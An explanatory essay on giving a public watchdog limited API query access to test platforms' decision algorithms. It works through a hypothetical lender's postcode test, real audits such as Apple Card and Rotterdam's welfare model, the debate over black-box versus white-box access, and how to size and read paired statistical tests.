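# Giving a watchdog limited API access to test platform algorithms

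## What the proposal is and the problem it answers

An audit interface is a controlled connection that lets a public authority test a company's decision-making software. The authority submits test cases and reads the results, and it may also retrieve specified records of past decisions. The company keeps its code, its models and most of its data. Legal scholars and computer scientists have worked towards such arrangements since about 2010, as a compromise between observing a system from outside, as any user can, and making its owner publish everything.

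The proposal concerns algorithmic decision systems, which are software that scores, ranks, prices, recommends or makes decisions about people or content. Such systems pick the next video, set the price of a hotel room, sort job applications and turn down loans. The platform is the company that runs the system, such as a social network, marketplace, lender or AI provider. The watchdog is the public authority, or a body acting for one, that checks whether the system complies with the law.

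### A lender under test

A hypothetical lender makes small consumer loans. An applicant enters their income, employment, postcode, existing debts and repayment history, and within seconds the lender's system turns these into a score between 0 and 1,000. Anyone who scores 600 or more gets the loan. The law forbids the lender to discriminate by ethnic origin, and the form does not ask about it. But the watchdog has received complaints from two districts where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. People there say that applicants across the river with similar finances get loans that they cannot.

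The watchdog can't tell from a single refusal whether postcode affected the decision, because an applicant who scored 571 might have scored the same at any address. To learn whether postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, it has to change only the postcode and repeat the test with enough different applicants that one unusual case can't mislead it.

The proposal uses ordinary technology. An application programming interface, or API, is a defined channel through which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. Lenders often already have one that lets a price-comparison website send an applicant's details to the lender's system and get an offer back. An audit interface would be a similar channel with different rules. The watchdog might submit 5,000 invented applicants twice each, once with a postcode from the complaining districts and once with a postcode from across the river. An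 input together with its answer is called a query, and the whole collection of inputs is called the audit set. No money changes hands, and the test does not touch any real person's credit file.

Suppose the system approves 62% of the applicants with the second postcode and 54% of the same applicants with the first. The parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions, is then eight percentage points. Income cannot explain the gap, since each pair has the same income. The watchdog might also use the same connection to retrieve last year's real decisions by district, without names. These records would show how the system treated the people who actually applied, rather than what it would do with a chosen test applicant. Rules set beforehand would specify which fields the watchdog may vary, how many queries it may send and which officials may send them.

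Computer scientists call this black-box access because the tester chooses inputs and sees outputs but not the inner workings. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect code, model parameters or internal calculations. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) define a target algorithm *A* that maps a set of possible inputs *X* to a set of possible outputs *Y*. The auditor submits some *x* from *X* and records *A(x)*. For the lender, *x* is a completed application and *A(x)* is the score with the decision. They were considering auditors who can do only what regular users can do. The same formula describes an audit interface, but there the auditor can submit far more inputs, can make them up, and has a legal right to do both.

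According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a later version for employment, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and compare the replies. Testing the lender with paired applicants is the same experiment run by machine. However, the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas a test of an algorithm usually targets one named company. Sandvig and colleagues expected such companies, especially the guilty ones, to organise against such tests.

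### The argument for a limited right to query

The case for an audit interface comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Many harms from algorithmic decision systems appear only in outputs across many people.
2. Outsiders cannot choose inputs freely, or send enough of them, to find those harms reliably.
3. Full disclosure of the code is often unnecessary for finding them, hard to interpret, and costly in secrecy and privacy.
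4. So a public body should have a limited right to query the system.

The best supported of these claims is that harms are visible only in patterns, though this is not true of every harm. Sandvig and colleagues describe a group of YouTube uploaders who, in 2012, gave their videos suggestive thumbnails and marked them as responses to popular news clips, so that the recommendation system would show them next. A single such recommendation could have many causes. It becomes a public problem only if it happens across the site, which nobody can establish from a single screen. But Sandvig and colleagues also report that in 2010 the economist Benjamin Edelman found what looked like hard-coded rules that put Google's own health service first. He did this just by running searches, so a watchdog does not need an interface to catch something that crude.

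Outsiders have found inventive ways to get data from platforms, but they can get only a little. Some use scraping, the automatic collection of what a service shows to ordinary users. Others set up test accounts that imitate ordinary users, or recruit volunteers. Rieder and Hofmann (2020) note in *Towards platform observability* that the French broadcasting regulator studied YouTube's recommendations with the accounts of 39 employees and four fictitious users. A German project did better in 2017, when 4,500 volunteers let it record what Google showed them about parties and candidates before the federal election, but its organisers could still see only what the volunteers saw. Sandvig and colleagues point out that data gathered this way rarely reveals causes, because nobody has varied anything. If volunteers from the lender's two districts get worse scores, for example, the reason may be that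 they have lower incomes.

Scraping a platform to test it also carries legal risk. One member of Sandvig's team received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In 2020 a US federal court took a narrower view, holding that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the act. The risk remains in Europe, where Le Merrer and colleagues, working mainly from French law, conclude that an auditor without a right to audit, granted by law or by the platform, is open to prosecution whatever the audit finds. Lenders are also harder to test than video sites, because YouTube shows something to everyone who opens the page, while a lender responds only to a person with a name, an address and a credit history, and applying under an invented identity may be fraud.

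Code is hard to interpret. Sandvig and colleagues remark that no disclosed program will contain a line that checks for race and then discriminates. Their best evidence is Reddit, a discussion site that publishes much of its ranking code. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what one part of that code did, and investigators ended up feeding data into it to see what came out. Rieder and Hofmann add that in large systems there may be no single place to look. YouTube uses one model to pick a few hundred candidate videos and another to rank them, and both depend on signals from billions of users. Interpretation is less of a problem for a small lender, whose scoring formula might fit on a page. But even a legible formula would not show the watchdog how postcode and ethnicity coincide in the lender's city. The watchdog would still need to run data about real or invented people through the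 formula.

Reddit keeps one piece of its code closed so that spammers cannot exploit it. This is a good reason not to publish the code, but a weak reason to keep it from a regulator. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) reply to the credit industry that evidence of damage from publicity might justify secrecy towards the public, but not towards officials or outside experts who are bound to confidentiality. The remaining arguments for limiting a regulator to API queries are mostly practical. *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms* (2020), a briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research institute) and the campaign organisation Reset, lists the drawbacks of code access for an inspector. Code changes, so one look is soon out of date. Standing access to the live code is a security threat, and reading it is slow and goes better with help from the platform's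 engineers. These are reasons to start with queries, but a regulator could still ask to see the code when the queries turn up something odd.

The conclusion also gives the right to a public body. The premises alone do not require this, but a public body can be given the power to compel platforms to cooperate. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that an independent regulator be able to demand detailed evidence and fine a platform that does not supply it in time. A university has no such power, and a platform can withdraw any access it has granted voluntarily.

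### How the idea took shape

Regulators faced a rigged ranking long before social networks existed. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and its staff tuned the display to put American's own flights first, which they called "screen science". When investigators discovered the practice, the airline's president told Congress that preferential display was the whole point of building the system. In 1984, as Sandvig and colleagues relate, the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered every reservation system to give anyone who asked its ranking criteria and the weight of each. Public disclosure suited this kind of ranking because it consisted of weighted criteria.

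Public disclosure looked dangerous for search engines, because a published formula would show spammers how to manipulate the results. In *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, the legal scholar Pasquale (2010) instead proposed "qualified transparency", under which platforms would reveal their secrets to regulators but not to the public. The model was the US court that reviews national security surveillance behind closed doors. Pasquale suggested an Internet Intermediary Regulatory Council, staffed by engineers, programmers and lawyers, to assist the two federal agencies responsible for consumer protection and communications. Its experts could study a company's confidential material in "reading rooms", over several days if necessary, without removing any of it. They would monitor companies in real time, partly because companies do not always keep old data. The scheme did not involve sending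 test inputs to the search engine.

Sandvig and colleagues called a version of this plan noble but thought it unlikely to work, because reading a complex algorithm does not reveal what it will do.

By then Pasquale had moved some way towards testing. Writing with Danielle Citron about credit scores, which US lenders use to judge borrowers, Pasquale asked for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to have full access to the scoring systems. Its technologists would see the datasets, source code and programmers' notes, and would run the systems through expected and unexpected hypothetical scenarios designed by policy experts. Most systems would be audited biannually, and those with a record of trouble more often. This is very close to the test of the invented lender, but Citron and Pasquale treated the test as one part of a complete inspection. They also wanted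 borrowers to be able to try out hypothetical changes on a model of the score. A person with an overdue bill could see whether another month's delay would lower the score by five points or a hundred.

In the same year, Sandvig and colleagues proposed "regulation toward auditability", which would free outsiders to audit platforms. Congress would amend the computer crime act to allow audits in the public interest, scholarly associations would stop treating a company's terms of service as binding on researchers, and someone would pay for a permanent "algorithm observatory". They preferred audits by a crowd of paid or volunteer testers, because having people use a website carries less legal risk than having a program do the same thing. Their plan gives government a role alongside researchers, users and campaigners, but no private access to the platform.

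The demand for a regulator reached the newspapers in January 2017, in The Guardian's *AI watchdog needed to regulate automated decision-making, say experts* (2017). The experts were Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, of the Alan Turing Institute in London and the University of Oxford. According to ITPro's *Calls for watchdog to prevent AI discrimination*, they had looked at cases in Germany and Austria, supposedly the strictest countries in Europe on automated decisions, and found that companies mostly had to disclose only general information about how their systems decided. Wachter asked for a trusted third party with "the power to scrutinise and audit algorithms", which could protect trade secrets and still tell a person refused a credit card whether the refusal was fair. The call left open how this body would get access to the systems.

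The German Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body that the federal government had set up the year before, wanted oversight to increase with a system's potential for harm. Most systems would need no special rules. As the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information summarised the scheme, the state would have to ban the most harmful applications wholly or in part. Between these extremes, the measures would include labelling, risk assessments, logging, licensing and continuous audits. Only the most dangerous permitted systems would face "always on" oversight through a live interface. Earlier authors had pictured inspectors who visit, whereas this interface would keep the authority connected while the system runs.

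The Ada Lovelace Institute and Reset came closest to the current idea of an audit interface. In August 2020 they gathered regulators, academics and industry practitioners to discuss how to inspect a social media company whose algorithms spread false claims about COVID-19. Participants suggested, among other methods, an API that would give only the inspector access to live platform data, so that the inspector could monitor inputs and outputs continuously. They also suggested tests set by the inspector, which the company could run itself and report on, or the inspector could run through a private API. The choice matters because if the lender runs the watchdog's 10,000 applications itself and emails a spreadsheet of the results, the watchdog has to trust that the spreadsheet is accurate.

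The briefing treats the API as one tool among several, alongside interviews with engineers, internal documents and the code itself. It also assumes that a regulator, or a third party the regulator approves, does the inspecting. Rieder and Hofmann, writing a few months later, wanted "accountability interfaces" that would also serve researchers, journalists and civil society, because they thought public debate needs continuous knowledge of platforms as much as law enforcement does.

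### Three objections

A platform can deceive the watchdog by answering its queries from a cleaner system than the one customers use. Query access may also reveal too little, since a list of scores does not explain how the system produced them. Citron and Pasquale wanted the code and the programmers' notes for that reason. The state may also misuse the power. Participants in the 2020 workshop feared that inspection rights designed to reduce harm in a democracy could help another government suppress free expression.

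## What each level of access lets a tester find out

Whether query access is enough depends on what the watchdog has to prove. A watchdog testing a lender, for example, may want to show that one ethnic group gets fewer loans than another (unequal outcomes), or that the lender's system would give the same applicant a different decision if only their address changed (unequal treatment). It may need to know which input or part of the system produces the difference (cause), and whether anyone at the company wanted it or knew about it (intent). If the lender promises on its website that postcode plays no part in decisions, the watchdog may want to check whether it keeps that promise (compliance with a stated policy).

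Laws divide these questions in their own ways. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) defines "disparate treatment" as the intentional use of a prohibited characteristic such as sex, and "disparate impact" as a policy that looks neutral but gives unequal results. A regulator who alleges disparate treatment in that sense also has to prove intent.

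The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) sorts existing audits into six methods: user surveys, scraping, test accounts, volunteers who record what they see, APIs and code audits. Academics and campaigners pioneered these methods, so most of them don't need a platform's help. A watchdog with legal powers can also demand records, internal research and training data.

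### Public pages and test accounts

A tester who scrapes public pages can describe what the platform shows and sometimes find a correlation. Researchers who scraped the freelance marketplaces TaskRabbit and Fiverr could compare workers' race and gender with their rank in search results, but they had no data on where the workers lived. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, customers may reasonably prefer someone nearby, and in a segregated city that preference alone would produce a racial pattern.

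Test accounts give stronger evidence of cause, because the tester decides how they differ. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used them to check whether TikTok obeys the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans platforms from using profiling to target advertisements at minors. The act counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban does not apply if a cosmetics company pays an influencer instead.

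The researchers made pairs of TikTok accounts with a German location. One account in each pair gave an age of 16 or 17, and the other 20 or 21. The two accounts had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). A program spent a day signalling each account's interest to TikTok by searching for relevant videos, watching them to the end, and liking and bookmarking them. It then ran every account for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, engaging with videos on the chosen subject and skipping the rest. The team dropped politics because neither the software nor human checkers could label those videos reliably. The other six accounts saw 7,095 videos, and an AI model classed 1,346 of them as advertising. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model's label about nine times in ten.

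The adult account interested in fitness saw 301 advertisements of the kind the act covers, and the minor's account saw none. The adult account saw 208 for gaming, and the minor's account saw 7. The minor's account saw more only for beauty, with 21 to the adult's 6.

Most of the advertising that reached minors came from influencers and brands, usually without a label. To measure profiling, the researchers took the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracted the share on the same subject among advertisements shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For influencer and brand advertising shown to minors, the difference was 84 to 93 percentage points. For paid advertisements shown to adults, it was 10 to 16 points. Solarova and colleagues stress that the minors' figure is five to eight times as large, but this comparison changes both the viewer's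 age and the kind of advertising. For influencer and brand advertising shown to adults, the figure was 60 to 87 points, so the kind of advertising accounts for most of the gap.

Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok's paid advertising complies with the act. Their evidence is consistent with that but limited, because the three minors' accounts saw only 28 paid advertisements in total. Each combination of age and interest was also tested with only one account, so one odd account could distort the result. Even a much larger study of this kind could not show whether the minors saw few paid advertisements because TikTok filters them out or because advertisers asked for adult audiences. To find out, a watchdog would need TikTok's records of what the advertisers requested.

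### Queries through an API

An audit interface lets the watchdog state a user's characteristics directly instead of taking a day to teach them to the system. This makes queries well suited to detecting unequal treatment. In the test of the lender, postcode must have caused the eight-point gap, because nothing else differed within each pair. Queries can also disprove a stated policy. If the lender promises to ignore postcodes, a few pairs with different answers show that it doesn't, provided the system always gives the same answer to the same application. But matching pairs, however many, can't prove that the lender keeps its promise to everyone.

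Unequal outcomes are harder to establish, because the measured gap depends on which applicants the watchdog invented. If most real applicants earn enough to get a loan at any address, the real gap will be smaller than eight points. Invented applicants also never repay or default, so the watchdog can't tell whether the lender wrongly refuses good borrowers more often in one district.

This second problem doesn't arise when the tester already knows the right answers. In the Gender Shades study, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, researchers sent photographs of faces to commercial facial-recognition APIs and found that accuracy varied significantly with gender and skin colour. A year later, a second audit found that all the services had released new versions with smaller gaps in accuracy.

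An API can also let a tester examine individual parts of a system that users only see working together. A harmful post may reach someone's feed because the moderation software missed it or because the recommendation software promoted it, and a tester using a scraper can't tell which. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, could compel a platform to give it access to these internal systems through a private API. The platform's engineers would have to build the API, and Ofcom would need its own programmers.

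### Records of past decisions

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates the bank, obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch that August and the first complaints. The department used regression, a statistical method that compares people while holding other recorded characteristics constant, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

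Queries would have been little use here because the law bars lenders from considering sex, so a compliant system has no such input for a tester to change. With records, the department could look for differences between women and men that entered through other inputs, and it could examine individual complaints. The bank gave reasons, such as debt, income or missed payments, for each decision the department had received a complaint about. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. To look for intent, the department interviewed witnesses and read several thousand pages of documents, and it found no policy of giving women lower limits.

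The statistical result is hard to check, however. The department did not publish the size of any gap, list the characteristics it held constant, or explain how it identified applicants' sex. The choice of characteristics can greatly affect the result. If women have lower credit scores on average because of past discrimination, comparing women and men with the same score removes that part of the gap. Women could therefore have received lower limits overall even if the department's finding is correct. The department warns that credit scores can perpetuate inequality even when lenders use them lawfully. The adjusted comparison suited its legal question because New York lets lenders distinguish between borrowers by creditworthiness, but a watchdog under another law might need the unadjusted gap.

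### Results of the platform's own experiments

Large platforms routinely test a change by giving it to a random share of users and comparing what they do with what other users do. Because chance decides who gets the new version, the comparison shows how the change affects people's behavior. A watchdog can learn from queries that a feed ranks angry posts higher, but it needs an experiment on users to find out whether this leads people to write angrier posts.

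Internal research also shows what a company knew and when, which is often the nearest thing to evidence of intent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook, whose feed around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. A regulator with a right to see such findings might have known two years before the public did.

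This evidence is limited because the company decides what to try and what to measure. Goldman Sachs, for example, let some Apple Card applicants with little or no credit history offer their record of Apple purchases instead. It ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its lending decisions more accurate. Unless the bank also compared women with men, a regulator could not tell from this result whether the programme had narrowed any gap between them.

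### Training data and documentation

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigations. It scored each of about 30,000 people between 0 and 1, and the city investigated roughly 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years seeking access to the model. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, 2023), Rotterdam gave them the trained model, the source code and the technical documents, and was the only city among dozens to give them this much.

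The city refused on privacy grounds to hand over the training data, the past cases the model had learned from. It sent charts instead, and the journalists found the data's rows, without names, in the charts' source code. People under 27 made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients but only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people. Yet age affected the score more than any other variable, and younger people scored as riskier. The city had also found some of the past cases through anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups. The model may therefore have learned whom the city had investigated, as well as who broke the rules.

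Testers can find possible causes of a system's behavior in its training data, but the data can't show them how the finished system behaves. Cen and Alur explain that developers can train very different models from the same data.

Documents are more useful for finding out what the developers knew and did. The journalists learned from Rotterdam's list of 315 input variables that the model used caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 variables to do with language. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age or district too often. The city confirmed that nobody had used the script, but said that similar internal checks later found bias and led it to suspend the model. A watchdog trying to prove carelessness would learn more from that unused script than from querying the model.

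### Source code and model parameters

Reading code works best when the system is small or the question is narrow. When the Australian consumer regulator took the hotel-comparison site Trivago to court for misleading customers about room rates, computer scientists reviewed the site's ranking algorithm. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), published by four UK regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, notes that the algorithm favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. A review of a DNA forensic program uncovered an undisclosed function that discarded data and could make the program include people whose DNA did not match. Testers unaware of the function might have run many ordinary samples without noticing its effect.

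A watchdog that has a platform's code but not its trained model knows less about the system's behaviour than one that can only send queries. When X, formerly Twitter, published the outline of its recommendation software, readers could see that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed. They could not work out what any particular user would see, because they did not have the model's parameters, the numbers it had learned from data.

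In Rotterdam the journalists could run the model itself. They compared the scores of groups of real people in the training data, such as parents and non-parents. They also made copies of the whole dataset, changed one characteristic for everyone in each copy, and rescored everyone. In both tests they counted the people whose scores would have put them in the riskiest tenth of the original data.

Parents were about 1.7 times as common in this high-risk group as in the full data. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure for parents with one child fell to 1.09, so most of the effect came from other traits common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. Changing only language had a much larger effect. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often when the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch as when they gave everyone good Dutch.

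An audit interface would have been enough for this experiment, because the journalists only changed inputs and read scores, without having to interpret the model's 500 decision trees. The extra access helped mainly because it let them see which variables to change. Failing the official Dutch requirement raised the chance of a flag by a factor of just over 1.5. The factor reached 2.22 only when they changed all the variables on Dutch proficiency together. A tester without the list of variables would probably have found the smaller effect.

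Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations from Braun and colleagues, so the journalists could not test whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. The news organisation ProPublica had the equivalent results when it examined COMPAS, a score that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. It found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The lender's watchdog would face a similar problem to the journalists in Rotterdam even with complete records, because nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

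### Does the watchdog need to look inside?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have white-box access as well as "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and the results of internal tests. They give five reasons why black-box access, which only lets a tester submit inputs and see outputs, is not enough. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may miss rare failures. It can't study the system's components separately. The inputs it chooses may give misleading results, and a system can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Explanations worked out from outputs are often wrong. Finally, knowing that a fault exists does little to help anyone repair it.

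Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe. She argues that an auditor should determine whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to locate and fix the fault. An auditor paid to do both would have a motive to find fixable problems. O'Neil avoids invented inputs and uses all the available historical data to see how a system treated actual people. In her view, a system's reasoning does not matter if it consistently passes a battery of discrimination tests.

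O'Neil and Casper and colleagues disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of access and different systems. Casper and colleagues don't count historical data about real people as part of black-box access, so O'Neil is defending a more generous kind of access than the one they criticize. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with large AI models that accept almost any text, where a single rare failure may be dangerous. O'Neil is concerned with systems that treat a group of people badly, a harm that is visible in aggregate results.

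The lender's form has only a few fields, so rare inputs matter less than they would for a chatbot. But if the system marks down applicants from the two districts only when they are self-employed and have short credit histories, the 5,000 invented applicants might include too few such people for anyone to notice. O'Neil's method would find the pattern in the lender's records if enough of them had applied. It would fail if residents had heard about the refusals and stopped applying, or if the lender had installed a new model last week, but queries would still work in both cases. The watchdog therefore needs both records and queries, and it can get them without inspecting the model's internals.

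Casper and colleagues make a stronger case about components. Suppose a fraud filter rejects some applications before the lender scores them, and the whole gap arises there. O'Neil is right that the watchdog can establish the gap without knowing this. But if the lender argues that the gap reflects real differences in risk, the watchdog can judge that defence only by knowing which component and which inputs are responsible, and whether they predict default. An interface that returned the result of each stage, together with repayment records, would provide much of this information without any code.

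The argument about biased reasoning is harder to settle. A lender could approve equal shares of applicants from both sides of the river, giving a parity gap of zero, while choosing carelessly among those from the complaining districts, refusing strong applicants and accepting weak ones. O'Neil's battery could use repayment records to test for this, but it can only detect kinds of unfairness that someone thought to test for.

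Casper and colleagues propose looking at a model's internal calculations instead. Their example is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. If nobody can recover a user's politics from those calculations, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations. The same test would probably not help the lender's watchdog, because postcode and ethnicity coincide in the lender's city. A model that receives the postcode will contain information about ethnicity whether or not that information affects the score.

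Cen and Alur start from the claim that the watchdog wants to prove. They write a legal requirement as a function *g* of the algorithm *f*, and the system complies if *g(f)* ≤ 0. For a limit on the parity gap,

*g(f)* = |approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2| − *η*,

where *η* is the largest gap that the law tolerates. If the law tolerated five points, the lender's eight-point gap would give 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, a breach unless chance explains the excess. To calculate this, the watchdog needs the system's answers and a realistic picture of who applies, but no code. Cen and Alur reach the same view of New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit.

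The law's presumption affects how much evidence a company will volunteer. If the watchdog must presume that the lender complies, the lender has no reason to hand over last year's decisions, but it has a strong reason to if the law presumes a breach. Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying the presumption. This is a serious gap because a statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm one. Under a presumption of compliance, an employer with a perfectly fair tool could keep supplying data and never get a significant result.

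Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, since auditors can learn how the system in use behaves only from the trained model. They count a hiring algorithm's observed ratings of job applicants as black-box evidence, a view close to O'Neil's. But they agree with Casper and colleagues that such evidence cannot reveal intent or show whether developers followed good practice. Casper and colleagues also suggest an API that would let auditors go beyond queries and run white-box analyses on the company's own servers without copying the model.

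For the lender and similar systems, these are the minimum levels of access.

| What the watchdog wants to establish | Minimum access | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform shows to users | Public pages, test accounts or volunteers | Surveys depend on memory |
| Unequal treatment: changing one characteristic changes the decision | Queries, preferably with a list of the system's inputs | Real people rarely differ in only one respect |
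| Unequal outcomes among real applicants | Records of decisions, with each person's group | Invented applicants may not resemble real ones |
| More mistakes about one group than another | Records of decisions and of what happened afterwards | Invented applicants never repay or default |
| Which component causes a gap | Queries that return the result of each stage | The final decision combines all the stages |
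| What a design change causes users to do | The platform's randomised experiments | Queries do not measure people's reactions |
| How a model came to learn a bias | Training data and documentation, plus queries | Outputs do not reveal where a pattern came from |
| Intent or prior knowledge | Internal documents and interviews | The same outputs can arise by design or by accident |
| Breach of a promise to ignore an input | Queries | Records may contain no suitable pairs |
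| Breach of a promise about how a ranking works | Code, or documents that the watchdog can check against it | Several formulas can produce similar rankings |
| Rare failures in a large AI model | Model parameters, or an API that can run analyses on them | Ordinary queries cover too few of the possible inputs |

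## How a test through the interface is designed and read

Before it sends any applications, the lender's watchdog has to decide what to measure, which applicants to invent, how many it needs, and what result counts as a breach. If it set the limit for a breach after seeing the lender's answers, the lender could object that the watchdog had chosen a limit the lender was sure to exceed.

Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for deciding whether data contradict a starting assumption. The auditor has to choose a tolerance, the rate at which it is willing to accuse compliant companies. To calculate an error rate, it also has to make assumptions about how it drew the inputs and what kind of system responded to them.

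### From a legal rule to a number

A rule against unequal outcomes becomes a limit on the parity gap, the difference between two groups' outcome rates. For the lender, the gap is 62% − 54%, or eight percentage points. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how a regulator can estimate this gap with few queries. For more than two groups, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) calculates the gap for every pair and takes the largest. It keeps the sign of the gap to show which group is worse off.

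Whether a lender passes can depend on which measure the test uses. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the selection rate for any group must be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If that rule applied to loans, the lender would pass, because 54 is 87% of 62. Yan and Zhang suggest that a small parity gap is a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, which is true when approvals are common. But a lender that approves 4% of one group and 2% of another has a gap of only two points and still fails the four-fifths rule, because the lower rate is 50% of the higher one.

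To check compliance with a rule against unequal treatment, the watchdog uses a paired test, in which only the protected attribute changes. Résumé studies have done this by varying the applicant's name, for example between Emily and Lakisha. In the best-known study, cited by Cen and Alur, white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names. The lender's test uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity.

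Suppose that 425 of the 5,000 invented applicants get a loan only with the postcode across the river, and 25 get one only with the postcode from the complaining districts. The other 4,550 get the same decision with both postcodes. The net difference is 400 applicants, or eight percentage points. The watchdog should report both counts as well as the difference. If both counts were 400, the difference would be zero, even though the postcode had changed the decision for 16% of applicants.

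### How many queries the watchdog needs

The number of queries needed depends on the smallest gap the watchdog wants to find and on two error rates. A significance level of 5% means a lender with no gap would fail one test in twenty by chance. A power of 80% means the test would catch a lender with a gap of that minimum size four times out of five.

Suppose first that the watchdog compares two separate groups of applicants, with approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The standard formula for the number of queries per group is

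*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *a* = 1.96 gives 5% significance and *b* = 0.84 gives 80% power. To find a two-point gap between approval rates of 51% and 49%, the watchdog needs 7.84 × 0.4998 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 queries per group. Finding a one-point gap would take four times as many.

Matched pairs need far fewer, because both applications in a pair have the same income, debts and job, and those can no longer blur the comparison. Let *s* be the share of pairs that get two different answers, and *d* the net difference between the two directions. The number of pairs is then

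*n* = [*a*√*s* + *b*√(*s* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

If 3% of pairs change one way and 1% the other, *s* is 0.04 and *d* is 0.02. The numerator is (1.96 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.199)², or about 0.313, and dividing it by 0.0004 gives about 780 pairs. Each pair takes two queries, so the test needs about 1,560 queries instead of 19,600 to detect the same two-point gap.

Most of this saving disappears if the system's answers are erratic. If 21% of pairs changed one way and 19% the other, the gap would still be two points, but the watchdog would need about 7,850 pairs. Before planning the test, it should therefore send a few applications twice, unchanged, to see how often the answer differs.

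By these formulas, about 110 pairs would have been enough to detect the lender's eight-point gap. With 5,000, the watchdog can examine small groups, such as self-employed applicants with short credit histories. If these made up 4% of the invented applicants, it would have 200 such pairs. The larger sample also gives a more precise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) of 7.2 to 8.8 points. If the law tolerated a gap of five points, chance could not explain the excess, and the watchdog could report a breach.

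At least, it could report a breach for applicants like the ones it invented.

### What pairs miss, and why the applicants must be realistic

If the lender's form did ask about ethnicity, but the system ignored the answer and marked down people from the two districts, a paired test that changed only ethnicity would show no difference in any pair. People in those districts would still be refused. The test would miss this because it holds everything else constant, including proxies such as district, through which discrimination often works.

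Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, note that an auditor worried about proxies could change those too, but they leave how to construct such inputs to research on causality. The lender's watchdog has done this for one proxy, the postcode. Other proxies may include the applicant's employer or how long they have lived at their address. Changing one proxy at a time can understate their combined effect, as it did with the language variables in Rotterdam.

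But the watchdog has to choose which of the differences between the two districts to change in the test. Incomes differ too, and the law may allow a lender to consider income. If the watchdog changes income along with the postcode, it measures the whole gap between the districts and can't tell which part of it is unlawful. Someone has to make a legal judgment about which differences a lender may take into account, because this can't be worked out with a formula.

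Unrealistic applicants cause a different problem. A carelessly written program might generate a 19-year-old with 25 years of repayment history, and the lender's system would score this applicant like any other. The score would mean very little, because the system was never trained on such a case and no such person will ever apply.

A test can mislead even if every invented applicant is plausible, because the mix of applicants may differ from the real one. Suppose the postcode matters only for applicants who earn between 20,000 and 25,000 a year, and 16% of them are refused a loan because of it. If half of the invented applicants are in that income range, the test shows a gap of eight percentage points. If only one in eight real applicants is, the real effect is two points.

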